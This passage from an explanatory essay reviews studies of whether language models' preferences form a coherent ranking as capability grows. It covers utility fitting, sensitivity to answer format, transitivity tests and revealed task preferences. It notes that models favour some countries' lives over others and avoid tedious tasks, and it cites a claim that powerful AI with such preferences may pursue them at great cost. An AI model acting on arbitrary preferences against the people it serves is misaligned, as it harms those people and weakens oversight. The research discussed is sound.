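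Critics of this view say that developers have far more control than evolution had, because developers can test a model in unusual situations, look for unwanted preferences and train again. Language models also start by learning from human writing, which might make their preferences less alien. A strange preference can be modest, like a robot's liking for one circle per parcel. The agent that kept collecting useless keys supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a preference can outlive its purpose. Their prediction about powerful AI also requires that developers fail to find such preferences and that an agent would go to great lengths to satisfy them.

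### Rankings that become more consistent

Researchers can use language models to check whether preferences become more coherent as capability grows. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times, and then looked for a utility function that predicted the choices.

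Their statistical model gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $u_x$ and some random variation with variance $v_x$. The chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ depends on how far apart the averages are compared with the variation:

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_x - u_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ comes from the normal distribution and turns any number into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84 percent of the time.

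Larger models fitted this description better. The largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if they chose at random between each pair. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

The team estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Its developers probably didn't intend this, so if the estimate is right, a model's preferences can become more orderly without becoming more sensible.

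Some answers depended on the order of the options. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose, and averaging over both orders improved the fit of the utility function. By Thornley's test, though, this could also be a preferential gap. Telling the two apart would require checking whether a few extra dollars settled the choice.

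### Answers that change with the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less order in models' answers in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answer scale or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.114 was the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

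They also had models compare job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking a model to explain itself before giving a rating shifted the average preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but had almost no effect on attitudes to hierarchy.

Khan and colleagues then returned to the value of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries over others, much as in the earlier study. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it gave the neutral answer for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent ranking resulted largely from the forced choice.

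The two studies are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues test whether choices fit a single ranking after averaging over the order of the options, while Khan and colleagues test whether a rating stays the same when the format changes. A format change that raised every rating by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

The choice of questions also matters. Many of the 500 outcomes differ so much that no plausible change of wording will make a model prefer an asteroid impact to a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues varied the wording, the language and the labels of the options for two models, and the rankings remained highly correlated. But the options in a survey question or a pair of similar letters may be nearly tied, so a trivial detail can decide between them.

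A forced choice can also make a weak preference look like a clear ranking. But a neutral answer doesn't prove that the model values all lives equally, since it may have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer. Keeping the neutral option and varying the numbers would be more informative. If a model stays neutral between saving 100 people in one country and 101 in another, it is not indifferent in Thornley's sense, because an indifferent agent would save the extra person.

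### Newer tests of coherence

A single ranking often predicts a model's choices well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models predicted, on average, 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. However, the first study also found a gap between its fitted utilities and the models' behaviour.

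*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test. If a model usually chooses X over Y and Y over Z, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. On every set of questions, every model in the study violated this condition significantly more than a single ranking with independent random noise could explain.

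A mixture of rankings could produce such violations. Suppose the traveller uses one of these rankings at random each time it chooses:

| Ranking | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Oakland | San Francisco | San Jose |
| B | San Francisco | San Jose | Oakland |
| C | San Jose | Oakland | San Francisco |

Two of the three rankings put Oakland above San Francisco, two put San Francisco above San Jose, and two put San Jose above Oakland. The traveller therefore makes each of these choices two thirds of the time, and its usual choices form the original cycle, even though each ranking is consistent. A language model might behave like this if different prompts bring out different characters. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes its preferences between countries.

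Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They rewrote each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues in seven versions, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a set of comparisons if it chose each version at least as often as any less desirable one.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
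|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model was more consistent when given time to reason, but the largest model was less consistent than the middle one. The test is strict, since a fall from 50 to 48 percent anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. Still, it shows that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices without predicting what the model will do when the options improve slightly. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) also found that reasoning made answers to the trolley problem more consistent across different wordings.

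Stated values may be less stable than decisions. When *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of each task, scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3 percent, while decisions in concrete scenarios varied by 2.5 percent. This is a reason to observe what models choose when the choice affects the rest of their task.

### Preferences that grow with capability

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as alphabetising a list or inventing metaphors. In others, they chose which of two questions to answer or which of two pieces of professional work to begin. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, the more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

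Some of these preferences look arbitrary. The models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference grew with capability. Almost all of them preferred questions resembling what they write about when free to choose the topic. They also tended to prefer scientific and technical work over real estate work.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks. If so, greater capability has made the models more consistent without removing their arbitrary preferences, and has strengthened one of them. But training could still explain the preferences. Models learn from text in which people often complain about tedious work, and a penalty for long answers could teach a model to avoid long lists. Giving the same choices to copies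 of a model saved before and after each stage of training would show when the dislike of tedium appeared.
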